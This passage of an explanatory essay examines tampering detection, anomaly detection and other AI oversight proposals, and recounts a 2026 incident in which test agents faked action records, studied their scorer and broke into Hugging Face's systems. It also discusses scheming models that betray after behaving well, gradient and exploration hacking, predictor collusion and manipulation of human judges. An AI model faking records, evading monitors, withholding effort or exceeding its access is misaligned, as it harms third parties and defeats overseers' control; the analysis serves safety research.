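These two tricks need different remedies. An AI that buys and resells electricity may leave every sales record accurate, so a detector would correctly find no tampering while the overseer was still wrong about the plant. Another measurement, such as a meter on the generator, would expose the trick. The AI could then keep up the pretence only by altering the meter's reading, which the detector is designed to catch. So the scheme works by taking enough measurements that a failure could go unnoticed only if at least one of them were falsified.

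How far this extends beyond power plants depends on how well developers can find such measurements. Roger and colleagues name three limits: people can learn only about short-term consequences, the measurements can cover only concrete outcomes that are clear to humans, and some things are hard or expensive to measure robustly and more than once. They still think that, for many tasks, knowing all the clear short-term outcomes that are cheap to measure would prevent most low-stakes oversight failures.

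They also make the bolder claim that tampering detection would solve "average-case narrow ELK in nearly all cases". The average-case standard is lower than the worst-case standard ARC sets itself, because it allows a method to fail sometimes.

In the next sentence, however, Roger and colleagues specify that they mean cases where people can robustly measure the concrete outcome as long as nobody tampers. Showing that detection would be enough in those cases is a substantial result, but it doesn't show that they make up nearly all the cases that matter. A warehouse or a water supply probably resembles the power plant. But a teacher's influence on a child, or advice to a government about a treaty, has few important results that show up within a week. Roger and colleagues count alignment research among the possible exceptions.

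The scheme can fail even on a suitable task. Someone other than the AI might tamper with the readings, and training the AI to leave them alone would not prevent that. Roger and colleagues consider this irrelevant in most scenarios, which is plausible for a guarded power plant but less so for anything that attracts fraud. Training may also fail. A model might behave during training in a way that controls how training changes it ("gradient hacking"), or avoid trying the actions that training would reward ("exploration hacking"). The overseers would then know from accurate measurements that the AI was performing poorly, but would be unable to train it to do better. Roger and colleagues think there are countermeasures, but do not know whether they will suffice.

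### Steps that need more than a yes or no

Several steps separate a finding of "no tampering" from the conclusion that people are safe, and a detector can complete each of them only partly or not at all.

In principle, people could pass judgements along the chain of delegates using only recorded statements and a detector that tests what caused them. When the owner compares two versions of tomorrow, she can watch predicted footage of the people in each one. Those people can also speak to the camera, and Christiano and colleagues suggest asking the AI what they would say in response to various questions. A predicted answer is itself a measurement, so a detector can check whether the words come from the person in the ordinary way or whether, for example, someone has faked the recording.

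But the detector learns what is ordinary from trusted cases, which involve people as they are now. Someone who has spent decades becoming wiser may give answers unlike any in those cases. If the detector flagged such people, it would exclude the judgement that the proposal is meant to obtain.

The owner also can't use the detector to learn about anything the cameras missed. With narrow elicitation, she could ask whether her successor had been threatened in a room without a camera. With a detector, she would learn only that the reassuring footage from the other rooms is accurate. She would fill this gap by taking more measurements under Redwood's scheme, or by asking more questions under ARC's.

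A detector that only answers yes or no does not rank plans. After it rejects the plans that involve tampering, someone still has to choose among the rest, and for distant consequences that requires the whole chain of later judges. The detector also doesn't supply a plan when it rejects every candidate, and the vault's AI can't wait for a better one while the robber is at the door. ARC addresses this problem by assuming that people are relatively easy to keep safe, which implies that some plan can protect them without tampering. If protecting people turned out to be very hard, even a perfect detector would only reveal that every reassuring prediction was false, which would leave them no safer.

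Some dangers come from the AI's aims rather than its measurements. ARC imagines a model that has developed the aim of producing paperclips. In training it predicts videos accurately because it concludes that it must to survive. Once deployed, it deliberately gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. ARC hopes that mechanistic anomaly detection would flag the change even though both behaviours use the same parts of the model. During training, the predictions vary with what the model believes, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After deployment, they vary with its strategy. A detector that noticed this would still give only a yes or no, but it would have to recognise unfamiliar reasoning in general, not just tampering with sensors.

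Timing matters most when a single action could be catastrophic. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP in 2023, host Daniel Filan suggested that one reason to look for anomalous reasoning, instead of checking whether an AI has killed everyone, is that the AI plans before it acts, so people could stop it in time. Mark Xu, a co-author of ARC's 2021 report, agreed and added that an AI might kill everyone without any sensor reading revealing it.

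Redwood's scheme needs an extra component to warn overseers before the AI acts, because they don't have the resources to review every action in advance. Roger and colleagues suggest training the predictor to forecast what a full review would conclude, so that overseers could check each action with little effort before the AI takes it. The scheme would then depend on another prediction being right in the rare cases that matter most.

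A long run of good results would not show that tampering had been ruled out. The Alignment Research Center points out in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* that people who keep improving their measurements after each failure may end up with AI systems that work well for a long time and then abruptly disempower humanity. Ten years of running a power plant without tampering is good evidence that its operators have dealt with the ordinary ways of cheating, but much weaker evidence about an action that the AI has never had the opportunity to take.

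## Harms that working sensors do not record

A tampering detector protects the accuracy of measurements but not their coverage, meaning whether they include the things people care about. If nobody has put an instrument in the river beside a power plant, the fish can die without any reading showing it, even when every instrument in the plant works perfectly. This is the main objection to the claim that detecting tampering is enough for safety, and it applies even to a detector that never makes a mistake.

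### Three plans for a power plant

Imagine an AI that searches for ways to run the plant and carries out whichever plan gives the highest reading on the electricity meter. It has found three plans. The figures are invented and put electricity and damage on a single scale:

| Plan | What the AI does | Meter reading | Electricity produced | Unmeasured damage | Value to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
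| A | Runs the plant normally | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| B | Runs it harder and empties hot cooling water into the river | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| C | Runs it at low power and falsifies the meter | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Without a detector, the search ranks B and C equal and puts A last, although A is the best plan for the owners. A perfect detector removes C, so the search selects B, which has an accurate reading of 100. B is worth 30 more to the owners than C, but 40 less than A. The detector does not affect the choice between A and B, because neither involves tampering.

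The amount of damage also does not affect the search. B would still beat A by 10 points if its damage were 5,000.

A detector can leave the owners worse off. If C actually produced 70 and the search was about to choose it, removing C would leave them with 50 instead. The number of tampering plans a detector has removed therefore doesn't measure how much safer people are, though this possible loss is a poor reason to tolerate false meters.

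The obvious remedy is to put a thermometer in the river and subtract the damage it registers from the score. The thermometer doesn't have to be good, because B scores only 10 points more than A and does 50 points of damage, so the search switches to A once the thermometer registers more than a fifth of that damage. The AI can't avoid the penalty by altering the reading, because the detector covers the new instrument too. Redwood's scheme for overseeing AI relies on this combination, in which people add sensors to cover the harms and the detector keeps the readings accurate.

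But a real search considers far more than three plans. If one of them releases the hot water a mile downstream of the thermometer, that plan now scores highest. Better sensor coverage rules out plans that cause the harms people have thought of, but the search can still select one that causes a harm nobody anticipated.

### Places without sensors

The river thermometer helps only if somebody thinks to install it. ARC's vault suggests a way to rely less on foresight. The diamond stands for human beings, and the footage that ultimately matters is footage of people who look safe. Owners who measure people directly don't need to anticipate every way a plan could hurt them. The plan might poison the water, foul the air or overload the grid, but if it hurts anyone, the measurements of people should record the injury.

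A catch-all measure like this misses any harm that never reaches a person, such as the loss of the fish. It can also record harm without anyone noticing. Suppose about 400 people in a town fall ill with some disease each year, and chance moves the number up or down by about 20. If a plan causes another 20 cases a year, every medical record is still accurate, and each year's total looks like that of an ordinary bad year. After ten years, a statistician would notice the 200 extra cases, since chance variation over that period would be about 63, but the AI would already have received ten years of reward.

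A reader commenting on Redwood's post on measurement tampering suggested that an AI might interfere with things outside the system that people are measuring. In the extreme case, it becomes a "power plant maximizer" that takes over the world so that nobody can shut the plant down. The plant's meters would be accurate, and the plant might generate electricity more reliably than ever. The reader thought this risk would always remain, because people can realistically monitor only a small part of the world. Measuring people's health wouldn't help much, since people can be healthy in a world where they can no longer switch off a power plant.

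Redwood's researchers replied that their argument concerned low-stakes failures, and that the answer depends on how the takeover happens. If the AI needs many actions over a long period, those actions must start in the part of the world it can influence before it has taken over. That part is relatively small, so people could hope to measure what happens there. Its size depends on what the AI can do, but the researchers found the idea plausible for an AI that runs a power plant. If the AI can escape in a few actions, they count the escape as a high-stakes failure, which this argument doesn't cover.

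The reader agreed that preventing escape seemed promising, but had trouble imagining sensors that could detect whether a model had escaped. The reader wondered whether information security specialists had thought more about it.

The reply makes the task much smaller, because people have to measure only the routes out of the plant rather than the whole world. If the AI can only set valves and sell electricity on one market, it has few such routes, and its owners can monitor each of them. They can also check that nobody has altered the programs on the server that hosts the model, and penalise any attempt to falsify that check. But an AI with open internet access and money to spend can influence almost anything, so its owners have no small set of routes to monitor. Even if the AI is permitted only a narrow set of actions, its owners will be monitoring only the routes they know about.

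### Harm that arrives after the reward

Redwood's researchers expect that overseers will usually have to judge an action within a week. If an AI postpones maintenance on a turbine, the turbine keeps running that week instead of standing idle, so the decision looks good. The meter is accurate, but the AI earns its reward years before the turbine fails.

The restriction to low-stakes failures is meant to deal with such cases. If each bad action does only a little damage, the owners can wait until the effects appear, stop rewarding the action and train the habit away. How much damage they suffer in the meantime depends on the delay:

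total damage = damage per action × actions per day × days until people notice

If an AI acts 100 times a day and each action does 0.1 units of damage, the total is 70 if the effects show up after a week and 36,500 if they take ten years. Whether a failure is low-stakes therefore depends on both what the AI does and how soon people find out. Copies of the same model in a thousand plants would multiply the total by a thousand.

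The owners can shorten the delay by measuring early signs of harm, such as wear on the turbine blades. That works well when engineers understand how the damage develops. When they don't, the owners might use a predictor to forecast what an inspector will find in five years and reward the AI based on that forecast.

Redwood's researchers defend rewarding an AI on predictions by arguing that, if the reward depends on the AI's own best guess about the consequences, the AI can't gain from knowing that the guess is wrong. They add that developers can easily obtain this best guess by continuing to train the AI to predict what will happen. But the training has to compare predictions with real consequences, which may take five years to appear. Until then, developers can only hope that a predictor that is accurate about next week is also accurate about the distant future. The argument is therefore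 much more convincing for measurements that arrive soon after the action than for delayed harms.

### Work that nobody can measure in pieces

Some work produces few short-term results worth measuring. Redwood's researchers give the example of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. An AI might have strong hunches about this problem that it can't explain to people. The researchers accept that if people can't judge the work until the problem is solved, even perfect tampering detection wouldn't expose an AI that avoided producing good research.

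Suppose a research group has time for ten of a hundred possible projects. The AI can tell that three of the hundred are promising, but it recommends ten others. The group can measure how many experiments the AI runs, whether its code works and whether its graphs match its data. These measurements may all be accurate, and every report on the ten projects may be true.

Redwood's researchers warn that, for some tasks, requiring the AI to work only in steps that people can check would sacrifice most of what it could contribute. If its advantage lies in hunches about which project to pursue, it would lose that advantage by having to justify each choice to people who lack those hunches.

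A better reply is to combine tampering detection with another way of judging the work. For instance, two AI systems could debate a project's merits before a human judge, and the AI would earn its main reward from the judge's decision. The detector would check for tampering with a separate set of measurements, such as the checks on the server's programs. This division is sensible, but it leaves the hard part to the debate. If neither debater mentions the three promising projects, the detector can't make up for the omission.

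An AI that holds back good ideas can cause harm without breaking anything when people depend on its work. If they are counting on alignment research to make the next generation of AI systems safe, and deploy those systems because they trust research that went nowhere, the missing work becomes a cause of harm.

### Actions that are over before anyone looks

The AI may not need to tamper with anything if a few actions are enough for catastrophe. David Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a critique of ARC's research programme by a former employee, makes this point about the vault. If the theft of the diamond is the catastrophe, and the AI knows that people no longer watch constantly, it has no reason to fake the picture. The cameras will accurately show an empty pedestal, but by the time people see it, they can no longer do anything about the theft.

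The best reply is Redwood's suggestion to check the predicted measurements first, which catches many of the harmful plans that a tampering detector alone would miss. The owners reject a plan if its predicted footage shows the disaster, and the detector rejects it if the footage looks fine only because of tampering. A catastrophic plan can then pass both checks only if its footage looks good without tampering.

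Footage from working cameras may look normal even when an action causes harm. ARC's predictor forecasts what the cameras will record over the next hour, so it gives no warning of harm that occurs after that hour or outside the cameras' view. Reviewing the predicted footage in advance avoids the problem of reading the sensors too late, but it still misses any harm the sensors would not record.

It also depends on the predictor being right about rare events, but training mainly makes the predictor right on average. Suppose it forecasts a million actions a day and gets one wrong, an attempt to seize power. Correcting that error would raise its accuracy only from 99.9999% to 100%, so training puts very little pressure on the predictor to correct it.

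Redwood's researchers also worry that the predictor and the acting AI might collude. That worry is hard to dismiss because they suggest building the predictor from the acting model, so the same model would both choose the dangerous action and forecast its results for the overseers.

### Betrayal for the usual reason

ARC hopes that mechanistic anomaly detection will expose an AI that has only pretended to be trustworthy, and this use doesn't depend on sensors. If the method worked, people could block the AI's first hostile action even if no camera would ever have shown its effects.

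Matolcsi objects that the AI might betray people for exactly the reason it had always obeyed them. Suppose it wants power in the long run. It behaves well during training because that is the best way to get power, then betrays people when betrayal becomes the best way. If "the usual reason" is broad enough to include that motive, the betrayal counts as normal. But if developers define it narrowly, they may get false alarms whenever the AI responds honestly to an unfamiliar situation.

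Suppose a bookkeeper plans from her first day to empty the firm's account as soon as she has sole access to it. For ten years she enters every receipt correctly, because one false entry might get her fired. Then she gets sole access and takes the money. Her motive is the same throughout, but she bases the figures in her ledger on the receipts until the last day, when she chooses them to delay discovery.

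ARC's test examines what the ledger's figures depended on. The bookkeeper had always judged that it was too early to steal, so that judgement explains none of the differences between entries. When her judgement changes, it affects the ledger for the first time, and ARC could call this a new mechanism without referring to her motive.

That seems a fair answer to the simplest form of the objection, but it requires trusted cases that contain no betrayal. Matolcsi points out that a scheming AI may already have done small, undetected harm during training. If the bookkeeper had occasionally pocketed a little cash when nobody was checking, weighing theft against the risk of discovery would already explain some of the variation in her ledger, and the final theft would fit the pattern. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to assemble a training set that is both diverse enough to be useful and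 free of such behaviour.

ARC describes another case that makes it even harder to say what the usual reason is. An honest predictor suspects that it is running in a simulation built to influence predictors like itself. It expects the simulators to introduce errors at a few key moments, so it forecasts those errors. ARC expects its method to flag this just as it would flag deliberate deception. But this predictor has no hidden aim and has always forecast what it expected to see. The only change is that its beliefs about the source of its observations have begun to affect its answers. To flag it, the test would have to count a belief that starts to affect answers as a new mechanism, and honest models acquire such beliefs whenever they learn something.

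One way to avoid the vagueness is to define an anomaly by comparison with another model. As Matolcsi explains, ARC often works on a simpler problem called safe distillation. Developers have a trusted model that solves tasks slowly, with long written reasoning, and train a smarter model to solve the same tasks quickly. They fear that the fast model gives good answers only during training. An anomaly is then any case where the fast model does something the trusted model would not have done, and the detector has to find it in the time the fast model takes to answer.

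This would also cover harms that no sensor records, since the detector would flag any harm that the trusted model would have avoided. Such a detector should be possible in principle, because the fast model solves the same problems and so contains the information needed to predict the trusted model's answer, but that information is hard to find. Matolcsi recalls a vague plan to match parts of one model's reasoning with parts of the other's, and he is very pessimistic about it.

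His extreme example is chess. The trusted model finds the best move by working through every possible continuation, which takes exponentially long, while the fast model is a very strong chess program. The two often choose the same move. To notice when the fast model deliberately plays badly, we would have to explain why they usually agree, and he can't imagine matching a neural network's activity with parts of an exhaustive search. He thinks realistic cases are similarly hopeless. The fast model might answer in a single step, while the trusted model writes out long arguments, searches the web and consults people. Explaining their agreement would have to include facts about what a web search tends to return.

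Matolcsi says that he never understood why ARC believed there must be a line between normal and treacherous behaviour. He doesn't claim that no such line can exist, so his objection leaves ARC's hope unproven but not refuted. He also says that the details are hard to argue about because nobody has anything close to a working algorithm. Anyone who relies on anomaly detection to stop a high-stakes betrayal is therefore depending on a method that nobody has yet specified.

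### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

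Much of the trouble began with tasks that were impossible by mistake. An estimated 30–40% of the practice programs could not be exploited through the specified weakness, and agents given these programs looked for other ways to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they held back from using them because they believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions to check how they had obtained each flag.

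The agents thought they faced a test of causal history, much like the one ARC proposes for the vault. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never implemented this check. But because the agents believed it existed, they looked for ways to falsify their records and to find out more about how the scorer worked. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and its main purpose seems to have been to learn about the scorer.

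According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), the agents obtained credentials and limited internal data from Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and disclosed it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned of its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

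A tampering detector that checked whether each passing score reflected a completed task would have caught any agent that submitted a flag without using the specified weakness. That would have exposed cheating on the test, but not the attack on Hugging Face. If an agent joined the attack and then failed its task, its low score would have been accurate, and the detector would not have checked it because it examined only passing scores.

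A detector that also covered the records of the agents' actions would have had more tampering to detect. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records they examined contained entries that agents had deliberately faked. An alarm about those entries might well have led people to the attack, since the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about their plans to fool the scorer. But every faked entry the investigators found was a small test of the technique, and they saw no sign of larger-scale use, although they couldn't rule it out. As far as anyone knows, then, most of the record of the attack was accurate, but it didn't help until somebody examined it.

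Detection might have helped earlier by preventing the attack. If training had taught the agents not to fool the scorer, they would have had much less reason to look for clues about it in another company's systems. This is the best argument for tampering detection here, and it is plausible, but it doesn't show that detection would have been enough. Wijk and colleagues also describe agents that joined the attack because they were generally inclined to help other agents, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

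OpenAI reports an earlier episode, in May, in which an agent needed a file that it couldn't find during training. It guessed that the file might have come from Hugging Face and used somebody else's exposed credentials to search there. The agent was searching for the file to do its task, not to fool a scorer, so a good score would have reflected real work. The episode is a small real-world version of plan B, in which honest success comes with harm to someone whose interests nobody is measuring.

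The agents believed that the scorer checked for cheating, which also complicates the case for detection. Such a check gives an AI that is still trying to get a high score a reason to study the check, and these agents harmed a third party by doing so. Training might remove the motivation to cheat before that happens. But if training only makes cheating harder, the search for a way around the check may cause damage that the check was not designed to measure.

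OpenAI had other chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up unusual network activity, and investigators traced it to agents taking ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. More accurate readings would not have changed the decision to let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

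OpenAI also says that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It had switched off some safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do. The outside investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, including this one. If the claim is true, a safeguard that looks for dangerous actions directly, regardless of their effect on the score, would have caught the incident. OpenAI plans to use the same approach to avoid a repeat, with tighter limits on network access, more alerts and monitoring of the agents' written reasoning.

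## Manipulation of the people who judge the outcome

Even if instruments cover everything that matters and the AI tampers with none of them, someone still has to judge from the readings whether the outcome is good. The AI, or anyone else, can influence that person. Subtle manipulation changes what people conclude or value without leaving anything they would recognise as wrong. A tampering detector doesn't catch it, because the measurements stay accurate. Christiano and colleagues concede that narrow elicitation, which gives people more information than a detector, doesn't catch it either.

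The gap affects Christiano and colleagues' own plan for keeping people safe, in which each person in a long chain chooses whom to trust with the next decision. Someone who looks at herself a day from now can see that she has eaten and hasn't been shot, but not necessarily that a clever acquaintance has talked her into a position she wouldn't really endorse. They also imagine a virus that changes her behaviour very slightly, with few observable effects in the short term, but completely changes her values over the years.

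### Noise and clever plans

Narrow elicitation corrects only explanations that people already hold, so "randomness" counts as an acceptable explanation for why Bob picked the number 7. As a result, people can't tell background noise from "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand".

Suppose an assistant reads a woman the news each morning and has to start with one of twenty equally important stories. She has no theory about why it picks the one it does, so the rule for Bob's 7 allows it to tell her that there was no particular reason. The rule would still allow that answer if the assistant had worked out that starting with this story that morning would lead her to leave her job in the spring.

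One remedy would be a more ambitious kind of elicitation, in which the AI tells people when something they wouldn't approve of has influenced them. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods they explore could ever achieve this, so they don't ask the AI about manipulation at all. They don't even ask whether someone's neurons are full of tiny machines that currently do very little. Instead, they rely on the idea that subtle manipulation is "rare by default", because it happens only when someone selects their actions very carefully.

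### The paperclip advertisement

In the main example, a brilliant marketer wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. He makes a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a woman decides that paperclips are great and devotes her time to making them.

Nothing in this story involves tampering. The cameras have recorded her life accurately, she is healthy and free, and she can review the reasoning that led her to paperclips without noticing anything wrong. But an AI that serves people's considered conclusions would now count a world full of paperclips as a great success and help her bring it about. It would also have had no incentive to warn her about the advertisement, since by her later standards the advertisement was good for her.

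Waiting for the harm to appear doesn't help with manipulation. When a turbine fails after an AI has neglected it for years, its owners know that something went wrong and can train the AI not to neglect the next one. But a manipulative advertisement changes the person who would have to complain about it, so developers never get an example labelled as bad.

### Averaging over futures that looked alike

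Before she saw the advertisement, the woman could have seen any of a great many others. She doesn't know how advertisements affect her values, so she has no strong preference among them, and she would be equally willing to leave her later decisions to any of the future selves who watched them. Nearly all of those selves would think a world of paperclips pretty bad. Christiano and colleagues propose to use this majority:

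1. Take a set of possible futures that look equally good to the person now, such as one for each advertisement she might see.
2. Have the AI predict what she would conclude about a plan in each of these futures.
3. Score the plan by the average of these conclusions.

With invented figures for 1,000 possible advertisements, and scores out of 100, the result might be:

| Who is judging | Paperclip plan | Ordinary plan |
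|---|---|---|
| Each of the 999 selves who saw another advertisement | 5 | 70 |
| The one self who saw the marketer's advertisement | 100 | 0 |
| Average of all 1,000 | 5.1 | 69.9 |

An AI that used only the scores of the self who ends up existing would choose paperclips by 100 to 0. The ordinary plan has a much higher average score, and nobody has to understand how the advertisement works, or even know that it is manipulative, to calculate that average. With these scores, the ordinary plan stays ahead until about 39% of the advertisements have the marketer's effect.

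The table has to count every advertisement equally. If the AI instead weighted each future by its probability, and the marketer was 99% certain to show his own advertisement, the manipulated self's judgment would get 99% of the weight. The paperclip plan would then score about 99 and the ordinary plan less than 1. The set must therefore include advertisements that the marketer could have shown but almost certainly wouldn't, so Christiano and colleagues widen it to cover the possible actions of adversaries as well as those of the AI.

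This requires answering counterfactual questions, or questions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. These are relatively easy when they concern the AI's own actions, because it already compares possible actions by predicting what each would lead to. They are harder when they concern the marketer's choice, which the AI doesn't make. To predict the effect of a different advertisement, the AI has to suppose that he acted against his own aims while everything else stayed the same, and no recording will show whether its answer was right.

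Christiano and colleagues think that an AI that anticipates the marketer must, in some sense, be working out the answers anyway. But they find it fairly plausible that solving narrow elicitation would leave the problem open, and they know of no other approach to alignment that needs counterfactuals for a similar reason. A tampering detector helps little with this step because it can check whether a predicted scene has a normal cause, but not whether the AI has imagined the right alternative to what the marketer did.

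The AI may also be less capable than the marketer. Christiano and colleagues think that, in the most likely case, the AI knows an adversary is at work but can't identify any of the specific actions he considered. They hope that whatever rough reasoning lets the AI foresee his success would also let it estimate what would have happened otherwise, which they call "plausible but far from certain".

Averaging has another weakness, which they illustrate with a thought experiment. Suppose people reason properly only in an atmosphere close to the one they are adapted to, and a slightly different one drives them mad too slowly for an observer to notice. If the AI considers 1,000 possible atmospheres and people stay sane in only ten, 990 of the verdicts it averages come from people who have gone mad. The average discards the sane verdicts as unusual, even though they come from the only conditions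 in which people can reason properly.

Christiano and colleagues therefore treat the average as a presumption that can be overturned by argument. For example, one could argue for a particular atmosphere because it most closely resembles the environment humans have lived in. It is not a good argument that a situation would have come about anyway, because other manipulators may already be shaping what happens by default. The AI could also act cautiously without knowing which changes are dangerous, for example by shielding people from some changes or agreeing with other AI systems to change things slowly.

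The exception is easy to apply to air but much harder to apply to culture. A university education resembles the advertisement in that it is rare among the ways a person could spend her youth, it changes what she values, and she usually approves of it afterwards. But most people would say that a good education helps her to think, as normal air does. Even with accurate cameras, someone still has to decide which unusual influences to treat like normal air.

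### Judges from a different future

The AI itself may also find it convenient to manipulate people. Christiano and colleagues want it to gather money and influence that people can use later. They would judge how well it did by asking future people how happy they are with the result. But making money in a competitive economy is hard, and it might be much easier to manipulate people into being happy with whatever they get.

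Their remedy is to separate the people who judge a world from the people who live in it. In outline:

1. The AI predicts the future that each plan would lead to.
2. To evaluate one of these futures, it uses judges who live in a different one.
3. The judges question today's AI about what it predicts, much as the vault's owners would question it about a proposed plan.
4. The plan's score is the verdict that the AI predicts these judges would reach.

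In another example with invented figures, one plan earns people a fortune and another manipulates them into being contented with anything. If people score their own world, the wealthy give theirs 80 and the contented give theirs 100, so the AI chooses manipulation. If each group scores the other's world instead, the wealthy give the contented world 20 because its people own almost nothing. The contented, who are satisfied with everything, give the wealthy world 100, so the manipulation raises the score of the rival plan.

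Christiano and colleagues claim only that making people easily satisfied can't improve the evaluation of their own world. If people in each world simply judged the other, the AI could still manipulate the result by teaching people to loathe every world but their own. They would give the wealthy world 0, and the manipulative plan would win by 20 to 0. Drawing the judges of both plans from a third future would prevent this, as long as nobody had manipulated the people there.

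The idea is a special case of what Everitt called decoupled reinforcement learning in 2018. Christiano and colleagues think it can probably work, but they see serious complications, especially that the judges may not share the preferences of anyone in the world they are judging. The idea also relies heavily on counterfactuals. At most one of the futures will ever exist, so the AI has to predict how people in one imaginary world would respond to its description of another. The description must be honest, which requires narrow elicitation, and the prediction must be accurate, which depends on forecasting skill rather than honesty.

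### Judging futures in advance

One reader of the report argued online that these schemes protect people mainly through the timing of the judgement. Someone who considers the advertisement before the woman watches it can see that she will end up devoted to paperclips and reject it, but someone who asks her five years later will hear that everything turned out wonderfully. Narrow elicitation would therefore prevent subtle manipulation only if people also judged well in advance.

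The reader pointed out that the paperclip example makes this look too easy, because anyone today can see that a life devoted to paperclips is a mistake. A real future might contain unfamiliar technologies, ideologies and social norms. Today's judges might be unable to tell whether its inhabitants were happy because things had gone well or because someone had changed what they wanted. The judges might then be tempted to rely on how happy the inhabitants seemed, which would be like asking the woman after the advertisement has worked.

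The choice of measurements can create the same problem. If the judges read reports written by future people instead of watching footage of their lives, people who have been manipulated will write favourable reports, and a detector will find no tampering because they wrote them in the ordinary way. Using judges from another future is not a reliable solution either, since the world they have to evaluate may be just as strange to them. On this view, the schemes still require the difficult judgements about the long-run future that narrow elicitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

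Christiano accepted much of this. He agreed that elicitation wouldn't directly help with manipulation, that simply deferring to future people would bring the problem back, and that realistic futures are far too complicated for people in 2022 to judge. He said that he and his colleagues privately called the bad outcomes "flourishing-prime", because they are so hard to distinguish from flourishing.

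Christiano disagreed about how hard the necessary judgements are. He thought they would ideally be very similar to how people already decide what to do tomorrow and trust tomorrow's self to decide about the day after. A person in 2029 evaluates 2030, after a person in 2028 has judged that 2029 is going well, so nobody today has to evaluate 2030. People's reasoning needn't improve as fast as AI does, because the AI protects them while they take their time. Christiano found the process "a bit scary", though no worse than ordinary life.

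Short steps make each judgement easier, but they don't expose a slow influence. In the first year after the advertisement, the woman behaves as she always has, so a careful judge would approve of her and let her choose what happens next. By the time her interest in paperclips becomes visible, the person responsible for noticing it has already begun to share it.

Christiano suggested "something more like a whitelist", in which people decide in advance what they want to influence them, instead of trying to spot manipulation in each case. The woman doesn't have to work out whether the advertisement is manipulative, because she hasn't put advertisements on her list. This is an improvement, since it is much easier to say whom one wants to listen to than to trace the effect of ten seconds of film over five years. It also fits his idea that judges should look at things like whether people are living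 normally, eating normal food and breathing normal air.

But any reasonable list will include other people. Christiano credited Wei Dai with the worry that the social processes crucial to developing people's views are also ones in which people compete with one another. That may make it hard to separate the social influences people want from manipulation aided by AI advisers. If a woman's list includes her brother, and his AI tells him how to win her over, then the AI influences her through him. Dai has asked how an automatic filter could tell messages written with such advice from an ordinary conversation about what is right.

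Christiano's *decoupling deliberation from competition* discusses the same difficulty at greater length. He would like AI systems to make money and fight wars on people's behalf, so that people can work out what they want without competition affecting their conclusions. Persuasion is hard to separate in this way, because people need to talk to each other to think well, and those conversations also let them manipulate each other. Christiano knows of no clean solution and expects the matter to be messy. People could agree not to use some kinds of manipulation, or form communities with their own agreements, but Dai notes that almost nobody is studying how to define manipulation or enforce such agreements.

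In the comments, Dai estimated that bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value, for instance if people adopt bad ideas and then have their AI systems lock those ideas in. Christiano guessed that mistakes the wisest people alive could avoid would destroy about 10%, and mistakes that are harder to avoid another 10%. Dai replied that Christiano seemed to be assuming that almost everyone eventually abandons the bad ideas they have been talked into, and asked what would make them do so. He also fears that shielding people from competition could make things worse, because standards of reasoning might then drift as clothing fashions do, with nothing to correct them.

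Both estimates are guesses, and Dai acknowledged that he had no direct evidence that societies go permanently astray. The two disagree less than their estimates suggest, because even with his lower figures, Christiano rated the loss from bad deliberation as comparable in importance to AI alignment. He thought it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

### How rare manipulation is

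The averaging scheme depends on manipulation being rare among the influences a person might encounter. Recent experiments provide indirect evidence about this by measuring how much AI systems can change people's minds when persuasion is the goal.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for cash prizes. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the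 debaters did. Across the first two experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

The AI seems to have won because it wrote more, and faster, than the debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

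This counts against the idea that manipulation is rare by default. The marketer's advertisement has a very unusual effect that he could find only by searching through a huge number of alternatives. Hackenburg and colleagues persuaded people without such a search, simply by telling the AI to persuade them with information. If they had rerun one of these conversations a thousand times, most versions would probably have pushed the participant in the same direction, so averaging over them would have preserved the effect.

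To cancel it, the average would have to include futures in which someone had given the AI a different position to argue for, which again means asking what another agent might have done. The problem would be worse if most people took advice from a few systems. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build the most persuasive models could sway public disputes by choosing which positions those models argue for. If one company's models advised everyone, changing which conversation a person had on a given day would make little difference to her conclusions, just as if the marketer in the advertising example had bought nearly all of the 1,000 advertisements.

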